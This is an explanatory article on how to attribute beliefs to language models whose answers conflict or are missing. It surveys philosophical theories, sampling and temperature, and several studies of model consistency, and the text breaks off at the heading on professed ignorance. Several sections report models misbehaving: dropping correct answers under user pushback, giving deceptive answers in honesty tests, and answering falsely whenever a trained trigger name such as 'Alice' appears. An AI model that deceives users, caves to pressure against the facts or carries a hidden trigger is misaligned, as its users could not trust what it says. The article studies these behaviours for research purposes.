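# Attributing beliefs to language models whose answers conflict or are missing

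## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the people who use and study them often say that a model "thinks" or "believes" something. People usually find out what someone believes by asking them and watching what they do. Anyone with access to a language model can try the same method, but it soon runs into trouble because the model's answers sometimes conflict.

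Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, describes asking ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, a question of taste. It gave opposite answers at different times, sometimes declined to state a preference until pressed, and would reverse itself. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a factual question, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Later models are steadier, but *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) still reports conversations in which models endorsed a basic fact and then reversed themselves or suspended judgment.

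When a model's answers on a topic conflict or are missing, it might believe whatever it says most often, or it might have no belief on that topic. It might also believe one thing and sometimes say another, or in some sense believe both.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The core of a model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a second stage, in which developers train the model further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. The weights normally stay fixed after that.

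The text given to the model changes from one use to the next. A prompt is the text a user supplies. The context window holds everything the model can take into account at that moment: the prompt, the conversation so far, and any instructions a developer has placed before them. The model uses this text and its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) likens this draw to a weighted lottery. The program adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the process.

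A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model is asked whether cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. At temperature 1, it will output "Yes" in 70% of runs. That share rises to about 84% at temperature 0.5, falls to about 60% at temperature 2, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

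Two runs of the same model on the same question can disagree by chance alone. They can also disagree because the question was reworded or the user made a different remark earlier, which gives the network different input and so yields different probabilities. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures the effect of wording on factual questions. An average score can hide this effect, because answers that change from right to wrong can be offset by answers that change from wrong to right. The study therefore counts changes in each direction separately. It also uses a stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every paraphrase.

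An instance is a model's weights together with one particular text in the context window. Two separate chats with the same model are two instances. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers the idea that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, a yes in one chat and a no in another need not be more puzzling than two people disagreeing. This idea would not help with the manganese answer, because iron and cobalt both came from a single reply.

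The record is the full set of answers that someone has collected from a model about some claims, along with any refusals and gaps. Silence is any missing answer in the record, whether because the model refused, said "I don't know" or produced unusable output, or because nobody asked the question.

### Belief, credence and assertion

A system believes a claim if it takes the claim to be true and this guides what it says and does. This definition doesn't require consciousness, although some philosophers would add it. A system can also relate to a claim in other ways. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that believing an earthquake has occurred is very different from having an earthquake as a goal. Chalmers also distinguishes stored beliefs from active ones. For example, a sleeping person has a stored belief that Paris is the capital of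 France. In a neural network, stored beliefs would be in the weights, and active ones in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a text.

Credence is degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. Keeling and Street describe three techniques for measuring a model's credences. A researcher can treat the probability of the token "True" as the model's credence in a claim, so that a probability of 0.75 becomes a credence of 0.75. A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answered "David Fincher" in 95 runs out of 100, its credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* would be about 0.95. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these techniques reliably measures credences accurately.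 The frequency of an answer changes with the sampling temperature, and it would be odd if changing that setting changed how confident the model was. The probability of "True" is the probability that this token comes next, and treating it as confidence in the claim requires a further argument.

Belief also differs from assertion. People who assert a claim present it as true and present themselves as believing it, but liars do this without the belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The oddness disappears when the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models recognize this difference. In one version, a character called Robin sincerely states that the side gate is closed but that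 she doesn't believe it. In the other, she reads "The side gate is closed" off a worksheet and adds her own comment that she doesn't believe it. The models accepted Robin's words more often in the worksheet version, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a rule they had learned about Moore's paradox rather than working out what Robin believed.

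The experiment concerns how models judge a speaker, but the distinction also applies to the models' own output. When a chatbot plays a flat-earther in a story or drafts one side of a debate on request, its sentences are poor evidence of what it believes. Sokol and colleagues therefore chose terms that do not presuppose a belief behind the output. They call an output an "endorsement" if it presents a claim as true, and a "suspension" if it explicitly withholds endorsement from both the claim and its negation.

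### Interpretationism, dispositionalism and representationalism

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief. The accounts most relevant to language models differ on where to look for beliefs.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On Goldstein and Levinstein's account, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Attributing beliefs this way requires observing a lot of behaviour. For example, if a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs over many steps) keeps opening the same folder when it needs a settings file, the best explanation may be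 that it believes the file is there. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a statistical test and find that the most capable models are usefully described as having beliefs.

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe a claim is to have the dispositions to act and react that a believer of it typically has. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, and think a little less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. On this view, the belief is nothing more than this pattern, just as being an extravert is nothing more than acting and reacting as extraverts do. The pattern allows exceptions, such as tactful silence in front of a friend who is proud of a new purchase. Dispositionalists and interpretationists use much of the same evidence, but a dispositionalist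 compares the behaviour with a familiar profile and does not have to find the best overall theory of what the system believes and wants. Schwitzgebel's own version of the profile includes conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, so behaviour alone could never show that a model fits it completely.

Representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is the view that believing a claim requires an internal state that stands for the claim and that the system uses in the right way. On this view, behaviour is only a symptom of belief. Schwitzgebel imagines a figure of solid balsa wood that always acts like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous. A pure behaviourist has to say that the figure has this belief, but a representationalist can say that it does not, because nothing inside it represents the claim. To look for such a representation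 in a language model, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from the network's activations, and then alter the activations to see whether the answers change to match. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists with language models, since researchers can inspect every number in the network. But they ask whether an internal state could count as a belief if it does not consistently guide behaviour from one prompt to the next, so unstable answers remain a problem on this account too.

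### Quasi-belief and belief*

Many people object to attributing beliefs to language models because, they argue, a model has no mind and so cannot believe anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish inflationists, who think that at least some everyday psychological descriptions are true of these models, from deflationists, who do not. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned early on that words such as "knows" and "believes" make it easy to see these systems as more human than they are.

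One way to keep working while that dispute continues is to treat models as having quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers does in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so inflationists and deflationists can both accept it. The term lets researchers set aside whether models have real beliefs, but it is easy to misuse. Saying that models have "mere quasi-beliefs" is a claim about their minds and needs an argument.

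Schwitzgebel's belief*, with an asterisk, does a similar job from the dispositionalist side by leaving conscious experience out of the profile. A model has the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese if it:

- consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- often says so, or something that fits with it, when the point bears on another question;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance of it;
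- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter;
- keeps this up unless it meets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel thinks that, by this standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably had no belief* about the elements near manganese, while models do well enough on questions about the capital of France to have a belief* about it. He proposes no sharp cut-off, but the ascription has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

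Neither term makes conflicting answers easier to deal with. If a model keeps contradicting itself about waffles, it is as hard to attribute a quasi-belief to it as a belief. The new terms do remove one excuse for not investigating, which is doubt about whether the model is conscious, but so does "belief" as defined above, since that definition doesn't require consciousness.

### Why a verdict matters

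Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes to be false. Suppose a model tells a student that the element two places to the right of manganese is iron. If the model believes that, it has made a mistake. If it believes the answer is cobalt, it may be lying. If it has no belief about the answer, it is doing neither, and a developer who tries to train it to be more honest is trying to fix the wrong problem. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluators presume beliefs whenever they define or measure deception. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, other notions, including intention and agency, also depend on belief.

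What we mean by "belief" matters in practice when a model's answers conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that the instability is only on the surface. A model might have steady beliefs and one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and simply say whatever serves that goal. Its shifting answers would then be evidence of lying. Someone else could take the same answers to show that the model has no settled belief to lie about. A developer would need to respond differently in each case, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which reading is correct.

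### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about language models often confuse three questions: whether a model has beliefs at all, which beliefs it has if so, and whether, for every claim, there is a fact of the matter about whether the model believes it. Keeling and Street make similar distinctions about credences. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that models quite possibly have credences though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, the attributions might be generally false because the methods of measuring them are unreliable.

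Someone could be certain that a model has beliefs, because of how it handles questions about Paris and France, and still not know what it believes about manganese. Better tests might remove that ignorance, but no test could remove indeterminacy. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how existing concepts apply to them. A dispositionalist would not find this possibility strange. Schwitzgebel calls a case "in-between" when some of the dispositions typical of a belief are present and others are missing. A thousand more answers about waffles and eggs might establish the exact proportions without revealing a belief. A representationalist has an internal state to look for, and so more hope of a definite answer, but whether a system uses that state "in the right way" can also be a matter of degree.

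## Collecting the answers and telling real conflict from apparent conflict

A yes and a no conflict only if the same believer gave both answers to the same question and meant both. An actor who denies something on stage and affirms it at home does not have inconsistent beliefs. So before applying any rule for combining a model's answers, a researcher has to decide whose beliefs to study, collect enough answers to see a pattern, and set aside disagreements that don't come from conflicting beliefs.

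### Choosing the believer

A chatbot company runs one set of weights on many machines and in many conversations at once, so we have to ask which thing has the beliefs, which we don't have to ask about a person or a dog. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares candidates including the model itself, the hardware, an instance, and a persona (a stable character the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant).

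Chalmers wants to identify what users are talking to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rules out the model itself because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. He rules out the hardware because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles several conversations at once. An instance avoids these problems because it belongs to one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models mid-conversation, such as from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers wants whatever the user is talking to to survive the switch, so he settles on the thread, a series of instances that carry on one conversation in turn.

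Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whose view Beckmann and Butlin also describe, reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism. They look for something whose behavior can be predicted well by attributing to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The model as a whole fails this test, but an instance passes, because we can predict much of what it does by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in its prompt.

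Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because a model, as it processes each token, stores vectors (lists of numbers) that it draws on when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, 64,000 links of this kind connect the prediction at the 101st token to earlier positions. Some of the stored information resembles a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active before the line began. If a service switched models halfway through that line, the new model would receive the words but not the stored vectors, and might well choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching to a new model introduces a new mind.

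They also take seriously two views based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the machinery in the weights that produces a given persona, so every conversation with that persona involves the same believer. Their evidence is that personas have an identifiable basis inside the network. In one of their experiments, a long conversation had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. When they slightly altered the vectors stored from its earlier turns, without changing the text of the conversation, it called itself a language model all ten times.

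One difficulty for the instance-persona view is that a new persona still has access to everything stored under the old one. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, kept his memories, and most people would say he was still one person. A deeper doubt is whether personas literally have beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the assistant as something like a character in a story the model generates. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters, in which case the assistant would have beliefs only in the way Sherlock Holmes does.

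Suppose a model says yes to a question and later says no. Whether these answers conflict depends on the choice of believer:

| Believer | Yes in one chat, no in another | Yes and then no in the same chat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Conflict | Conflict |
| Instance | Two believers | Conflict or change of mind, unless the service switched models |
| Thread | Two believers | Conflict or change of mind |
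| Instance-persona | Two believers | Conflict or change of mind, if the persona stayed the same |
| Model-persona | Conflict, if both chats had the same persona | Conflict or change of mind, if the persona stayed the same |

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) show in *From Prompts to Posteriors* how much conflict can depend on this choice. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules of probability. For example, two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, and a broad event should be at least as probable as any narrower event within it. Anyone who breaks these rules can lose money on a set of bets whatever happens. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets,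 exactly one of which will pay out 1.

The answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule when each question was asked in its own chat. Asking the same questions in one chat lowered the rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. If each chat is a separate believer, most of the conflict in these two models' answers was between believers. But a model can fit later numbers to earlier ones in the same chat, so consistency within a chat does not show that the model had a settled view before the chat began.

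Choosing the instance can also hide conflict. If a researcher asks a question in a hundred fresh chats and counts each chat as a separate believer, no chat can contradict itself, because each has given only one answer. But then the researcher has no single believer whose view would help predict the answer in the next chat. A developer who wants to know how a model will answer its next million users should therefore choose the weights or the model-persona, while someone investigating what went wrong in one long session should choose the instance. It is best to choose before seeing the answers, to avoid picking whichever believer looks most consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing for coherence only within that role, because it is not clear that different roles should agree.

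### Varying the question

A model's answer to a single prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model's belief. A researcher can test this by changing the prompt in ways that should not matter to someone who believes the claim.

To test whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a researcher can reword the question and also ask about claims that contradict it. If the model agrees that Canberra is the capital and, in another chat, agrees that Sydney is, it may just have a habit of saying yes. Changing the format can expose other habits. A model that picks Canberra from a list may be picking the first option, so the researcher should shuffle the options and also let the model answer in its own words. Asking in other languages helps too, though translation can create apparent conflicts. For example, the Spanish word "billón" means a million million, so a model that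 affirms a figure in "billions" in English and denies the same figure in "billones" may be right both times.

Changing the task matters most, because a belief should also show in what a system does. The researcher might ask for help addressing a letter to Australia's parliament, or for a plan to visit the capital by train from Sydney, without mentioning Canberra. A researcher can also ask about related facts, such as where the High Court of Australia sits or which territory surrounds the capital. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats correct answers to neighbouring questions as evidence that a model's belief has some structure, since a model could have memorized a single answer.

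The researcher should put each version to the model many times and record the exact prompt, model version and temperature with every answer. Using several methods helps when measuring credence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used all three techniques that Keeling and Street describe, because researchers have not agreed on which is best.

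### Chance and ambiguity

Some disagreement is only sampling noise. Suppose a model answers yes in 14 of 20 runs (70%) with one wording and in 9 of 20 (45%) with another. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 15 percentage points. The 25-point gap is less than twice that, so it could easily be due to chance. If the same shares came from 200 runs of each wording, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the wording would almost certainly be making a difference.

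Conflicting answers to the same prompt need separate treatment, because only the random draw differs between runs. If a model says yes in 70% of runs, the split may reflect a single state of uncertainty, though Keeling and Street's doubts about inferring credences from frequencies still apply. The split does not show that the model believes the claim on some runs and disbelieves it on others.

Answers can also differ because the question has two meanings. The correct answer to "Is New York bigger than Los Angeles?" is yes for population and no for land area. Asking about population and area separately removes the ambiguity. If the model then answers each question consistently, it never had conflicting beliefs. If it still answers both yes and no about population, the ambiguity does not explain the conflict.

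### Role-play

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined role-play using MASK, prompts that other researchers designed to test honesty. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The agent learns of an incident there, and then the president asks whether everything is secure.

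Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was. This was dishonest by MASK's standard, because it contradicted a fact in the prompt. But Gemini had also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with the president, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing. When asked who would write one, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made Gemini notice that the scene was artificial, so its answers don't prove that it knew this when it replied to the president. Still, the narration in its reply is good evidence that the agent's assurance was not a report of what Gemini believed.

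A simple check is to tell the model that it can stop role-playing and then repeat the question. Smith and colleagues found that this almost always made Gemini drop a MASK character and identify itself correctly. If the model drops an answer when it drops the character, that answer should not count as conflicting with what the model says as itself. If the persona is the believer, however, the character must be deep and stable enough to count as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles, such as Charles Darwin, that a model can play while remaining the assistant underneath.

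### Deference to the user

Models often change an answer when a user objects. The change might reflect a new belief, or it might only be a polite concession.

Pal and colleagues tested whether models give way more readily on answers they are less sure of, as a sensible person would. They asked seven models questions, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and challenged the answers with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". They then scored whether models were more likely to stick to an answer when they had been more confident in it before the challenge, on a scale from −1 (always less likely) to +1 (always more likely). With confidence measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, and Llama 0.04. On a set of short factual questions Llama scored −0.89, so it was more likely to abandon an answer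 the more confident it had been.

A reversal by GPT-4o is therefore some evidence that its original belief was weak, while a reversal by Llama is little evidence of what it believes. To tell a concession from a change of mind, the researcher can ask the question again in a new chat without the objection. The researcher can also challenge both right and wrong answers. A model that gives way equally often in both cases is responding to the objection rather than to the facts.

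Some deference is reasonable, since a patient, for example, usually knows more than a chatbot about the location of their pain. *BASIL* (2025) therefore starts from the model's own initial estimate and compares the change in its stated probability with the change that would follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Only a shift beyond what the evidence supports counts as excessive deference. This method does not assume that the stated probabilities correspond to anything inside the model.

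### Lying

Lying is the hardest case to rule out, because the researcher has to know what the model believes before calling an answer a lie.

Smith and colleagues examined a test that seemed to avoid this problem. It asks a multiple-choice question about a modified virus, adds that the right answer will help the user build a biological weapon, and allows the model to reply only with a letter. A model that picks the wrong letter here, but the right one when the weapon isn't mentioned, would seem to be lying. But Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a liar would have kept quiet about. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely caught between refusing a harmful request and obeying the instruction to give one letter, though they allow that it might have tried to deceive and failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.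 On either reading, the wrong letter is poor evidence that Gemma had stopped believing the right answer.

Training can make a model say false things in response to a simple cue. For example, researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may know that its answers to Alice are false, or it may have learned that the name changes which answer is right.

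Smith and colleagues think that questioning a model is often enough to establish a belief if the model has no reason to deceive and its answers stay the same when the questions are rephrased. A model that is keeping up a lie could also pass this test, by giving the same false answer each time. If it writes in its reasoning that it means to deceive, the deception is usually clear, but models do not always write down what drives their answers. Without such a statement, the researcher has to ask the question in a setting where the model has no motive to lie, and then assume, perhaps wrongly, that it held the same belief in the original conversation.

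### A context that changes the belief

If a user tells a model that a museum closed last week and the model stops recommending it, the change isn't inconsistent, because the model has new information. False information in a prompt can change a model's belief in the same way, and the changed belief is then easy to mistake for a lie.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. They adapted these instructions from an experiment meant to make models lie about their identity. Gemini said it was Qwen, and it was very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Strong evidence that it could not be Qwen worked, and so did prompts close to jailbreaks, which are designed to break through a model's training. The four models they asked about plausibility also found these instructions far more believable than the MASK prompts. Smith and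 colleagues conclude that the instructions probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. If so, Gemini was being honest when it said it was Qwen.

Gemini may have just been obeying its opening instructions, as developers train it to do. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because telling the model to "Pretend you are Qwen" or to pretend to be a much less plausible character did not have the same effect. The comparison is not quite fair, since an instruction to pretend implies that the claim is false, and an obedient model could take that into account. But the changed-belief explanation is also natural because a model cannot look at itself to check what it is, and its prompt may offer no other clue to its identity.

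How a researcher records this case depends on whether they treat the instance or the weights as the believer. If the instance is the believer, one instance believes that it is Qwen and another believes that it is Gemini, so their beliefs do not conflict. If the weights are the believer, the researcher can still avoid recording a contradiction by noting what each context supplied. Gemini believes that it is Gemini when nothing in the context suggests otherwise, and believes that it is Qwen when its instructions identify it as Qwen, much as a person believes different things about the weather on different days. A prompt that only rewords a question gives the model no such reason to change its answer.

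### What real conflict looks like

Some conflicts remain after all these checks. The clearest examples come from experiments that compare a model's answers with each other, regardless of whether any of them is correct.

Pal and colleagues did this with medical records. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new probability. They also had the model estimate how likely those further measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not. Bayes' rule determines what the new probability should be, given the other three numbers. Suppose a model starts at 0.3 and thinks that the new measurements have a probability of 0.6 with diabetes and 0.2 without it. The new probability should be

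(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

If the model instead says 0.8, its four numbers cannot all belong to one coherent set of credences.

The researchers scored each model by the average squared gap between the stated and calculated values. In the example the squared gap is about 0.06, which was also the average for Llama, the most consistent of the seven models. The others scored between 0.11 and 0.25, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a typical gap of about 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability stated after seeing all the measurements predicted the real diagnosis less well than the one stated before seeing them. The test doesn't show which of a model's numbers is wrong, but it may often be the likelihood of a particular set of measurements, which is hard to estimate.

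Pal and colleagues also tested whether models bet in line with their stated probabilities. They obtained each model's probabilities for open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should bet on it if the market's probability is 0.5. No model bet in line with its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so not knowing how to bet does not explain the mismatch.

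Even if seeing the market's figure changed the models' beliefs, a forecaster who moves part of the way from 0.7 towards 0.5 still has a probability above 0.5 and should still bet on the event. The models' bets were also fairly consistent with each other, though they did not match the stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues asked for bets under two goals, one of which penalized large risks more heavily, and the directions of each model's bets under the two goals correlated at around 85 to 90%. An interpretationist might treat the bets as better evidence of belief than the stated probabilities, or might attribute two separate bodies of belief, as the view called fragmentation allows.

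These models had little chance to reason before answering, often with a single character, and most of them are now old. Filbry and colleagues tested models in a simulated laboratory, where they had to identify proteins from test results. Recent models that reasoned before answering came close to the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule required. Without reasoning, they diverged substantially after only a few experiments. Part of what Pal and colleagues found may therefore be a failure to work out what follows from a belief, rather than the lack of a stable belief.

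Reasoning does not remove every conflict. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which connects the probability of an event with its probability under each possible condition. Suppose a model gives a storm a probability of 0.4, and a flight delay a probability of 0.9 if there is a storm and 0.2 if there is not. It should then give a delay a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.48. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times as well as the least coherent. The persistent failures were specific to particular questions, were unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and tended to occur where the model was wrong about the facts. A researcher should therefore check for conflict claim by claim, because a good average score can hide a few topics on which a model's answers persistently conflict.

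In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) had models update their probabilities by several methods and measured how far each result departed from Bayes' rule. According to Filbry and colleagues, the comparison used the models' own starting probabilities and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance on the task than exact calculation from the model's own numbers. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' starting probabilities fit the world poorly. Pal and colleagues had found the opposite for most of their models, whose calculated probabilities predicted diabetes better than their stated ones. A departure from Bayes' rule therefore shows that a model's numbers conflict, but not which number to trust.

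A model's beliefs can also shift as a conversation gets longer, even without new evidence. This is hard to measure with ordinary test questions, because a model that changes its answer may only be correcting a mistake. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct. In an invented example, a question asks for an even number and offers 4, 8 and 12. A model that favours 8 at first and later acts as though it had favoured 12 has not corrected an error.

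Tsujimura and colleagues found that further training on code and mathematics improved this kind of consistency, but that increasing model size alone did not. The models with that training also made more logical errors. A model's beliefs can therefore become more stable while its reasoning from them gets worse, so researchers should not use the number of contradictions in a conversation to measure how stable the beliefs are.

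*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a related failure in a guessing game. The model is supposed to pick a secret target and answer yes or no to the user's guesses, but it does not reliably keep the same target between turns. When early and late answers fit no single target, they conflict even if each one was honest. The model may never have had a settled choice to report.

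Real conflict can still be slight. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities read from models' internal states were rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments were usually enough to make them so. Someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.41 to two outcomes, when exactly one must happen, is incoherent because the total is 1.01, but still has a reasonable grasp of the situation. Conflict makes belief hard to attribute when a model firmly affirms a claim and also firmly denies it.

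### The bridge record

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model believes about a particular bridge. Claim p is "the bridge opened before 1900", and claim q is "the bridge is built of iron". The researcher chooses the model-persona as the believer, namely the weights running the default assistant, so answers from different chats count as answers from one believer. Four prompts, each in its own chat, ask about both claims in different words and for different tasks. No prompt assigns a character, expresses the user's opinion or supplies facts about the bridge. Both claims have a clear meaning, the researcher has found no sign of lying, and each prompt gives the same result every time. The record looks like this:

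| Prompt | p: the bridge opened before 1900 | q: the bridge is built of iron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No answer | No answer |

The model's answers to each of the first three prompts are consistent, because a bridge of any age can be built of iron or of something else. The conflict appears only when the researcher combines the answers from all three, since no bridge fits all three descriptions. Each claim has two yeses and one no, but only prompt 1 produced a yes to both claims, and no prompt produced a no to both. Prompt 4 adds no yes or no to either count, and what the researcher can learn from it depends on whether the model refused, said it didn't know or produced something unusable.

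## What can be read from a missing answer

The bridge record may have no answer to prompt 4 because the developer had told the model not to discuss infrastructure, or because the model had never come across the bridge. The model may have seen two histories that give different opening dates and declined to choose between them. It may also have produced broken formatting that the researcher's software could not read. The missing answer would be evidence for something different in each case, and in some cases it would not be evidence about belief.

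The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways of failing to believe a claim: believing its negation, suspending judgment, and having no attitude toward it. Silence alone doesn't establish any of the three, because someone who believes a claim can also keep quiet about it.

### Refusals

A model's refusal to explain how to pick a lock is evidence of a rule against giving such help, but hardly evidence that the model has no beliefs about locks. To learn about those beliefs, a researcher has to ask something the rule allows, such as which parts a common door lock contains.

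Readers often can't tell from the wording whether a model declined because of a rule or because it didn't know the answer. "I can't help with that" could mean either. Even detecting refusals is hard, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that open-source tools for detecting them perform much worse than proprietary ones.

The causes also overlap inside the network. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for declining in a small model, Qwen3-4B: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request conflicts with human values. They built pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should make the model decline. For example, "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" has an answer, but the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel,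 does not. For each reason, they averaged the difference in activations between the two questions across 64 pairs. The result was a direction, a list of numbers they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model worked on a new question. Adding it generally made the model decline more often, and subtracting it, less often. Each reason's direction also affected how often the model declined for the other two, which suggests that all three share a component.

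*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes both kinds of refusal as sharing a commitment to decline, which then takes a different form depending on the reason. If that is right, a question that merely looks dangerous might trigger the shared part and lead a model to claim not to know something it knows.

Some replies that look like missing answers are assertions. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). Llama 3.1 said that it couldn't provide information on that when they steered it along a direction for safety refusals, but said there was no record of any such person when they used a direction for unanswerable questions. Gemma 3 called it a trick question and said that neither man had children. Recording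 these last two replies as "no answer" would discard two false statements. Treating them as the models' beliefs would be just as wrong, because the researchers altered the models' activations to produce them.

A better way to tell whether a missing answer is due to a rule or to ignorance is to change the rules and keep the question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does this with questions about images. Under one instruction, the model must refuse if the image lacks the evidence. Under a second, it must refuse only harmful requests, and under a third, it must refuse questions that "should not be answered", with no reason given. All the questions are harmless, so if a model refuses on safety grounds under the second instruction, the instruction has affected requests it was not meant to cover. The same method would work for the bridge. If the model answers once its instructions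 allow it to discuss infrastructure, it failed to answer earlier because of a rule.

### Professed ignorance

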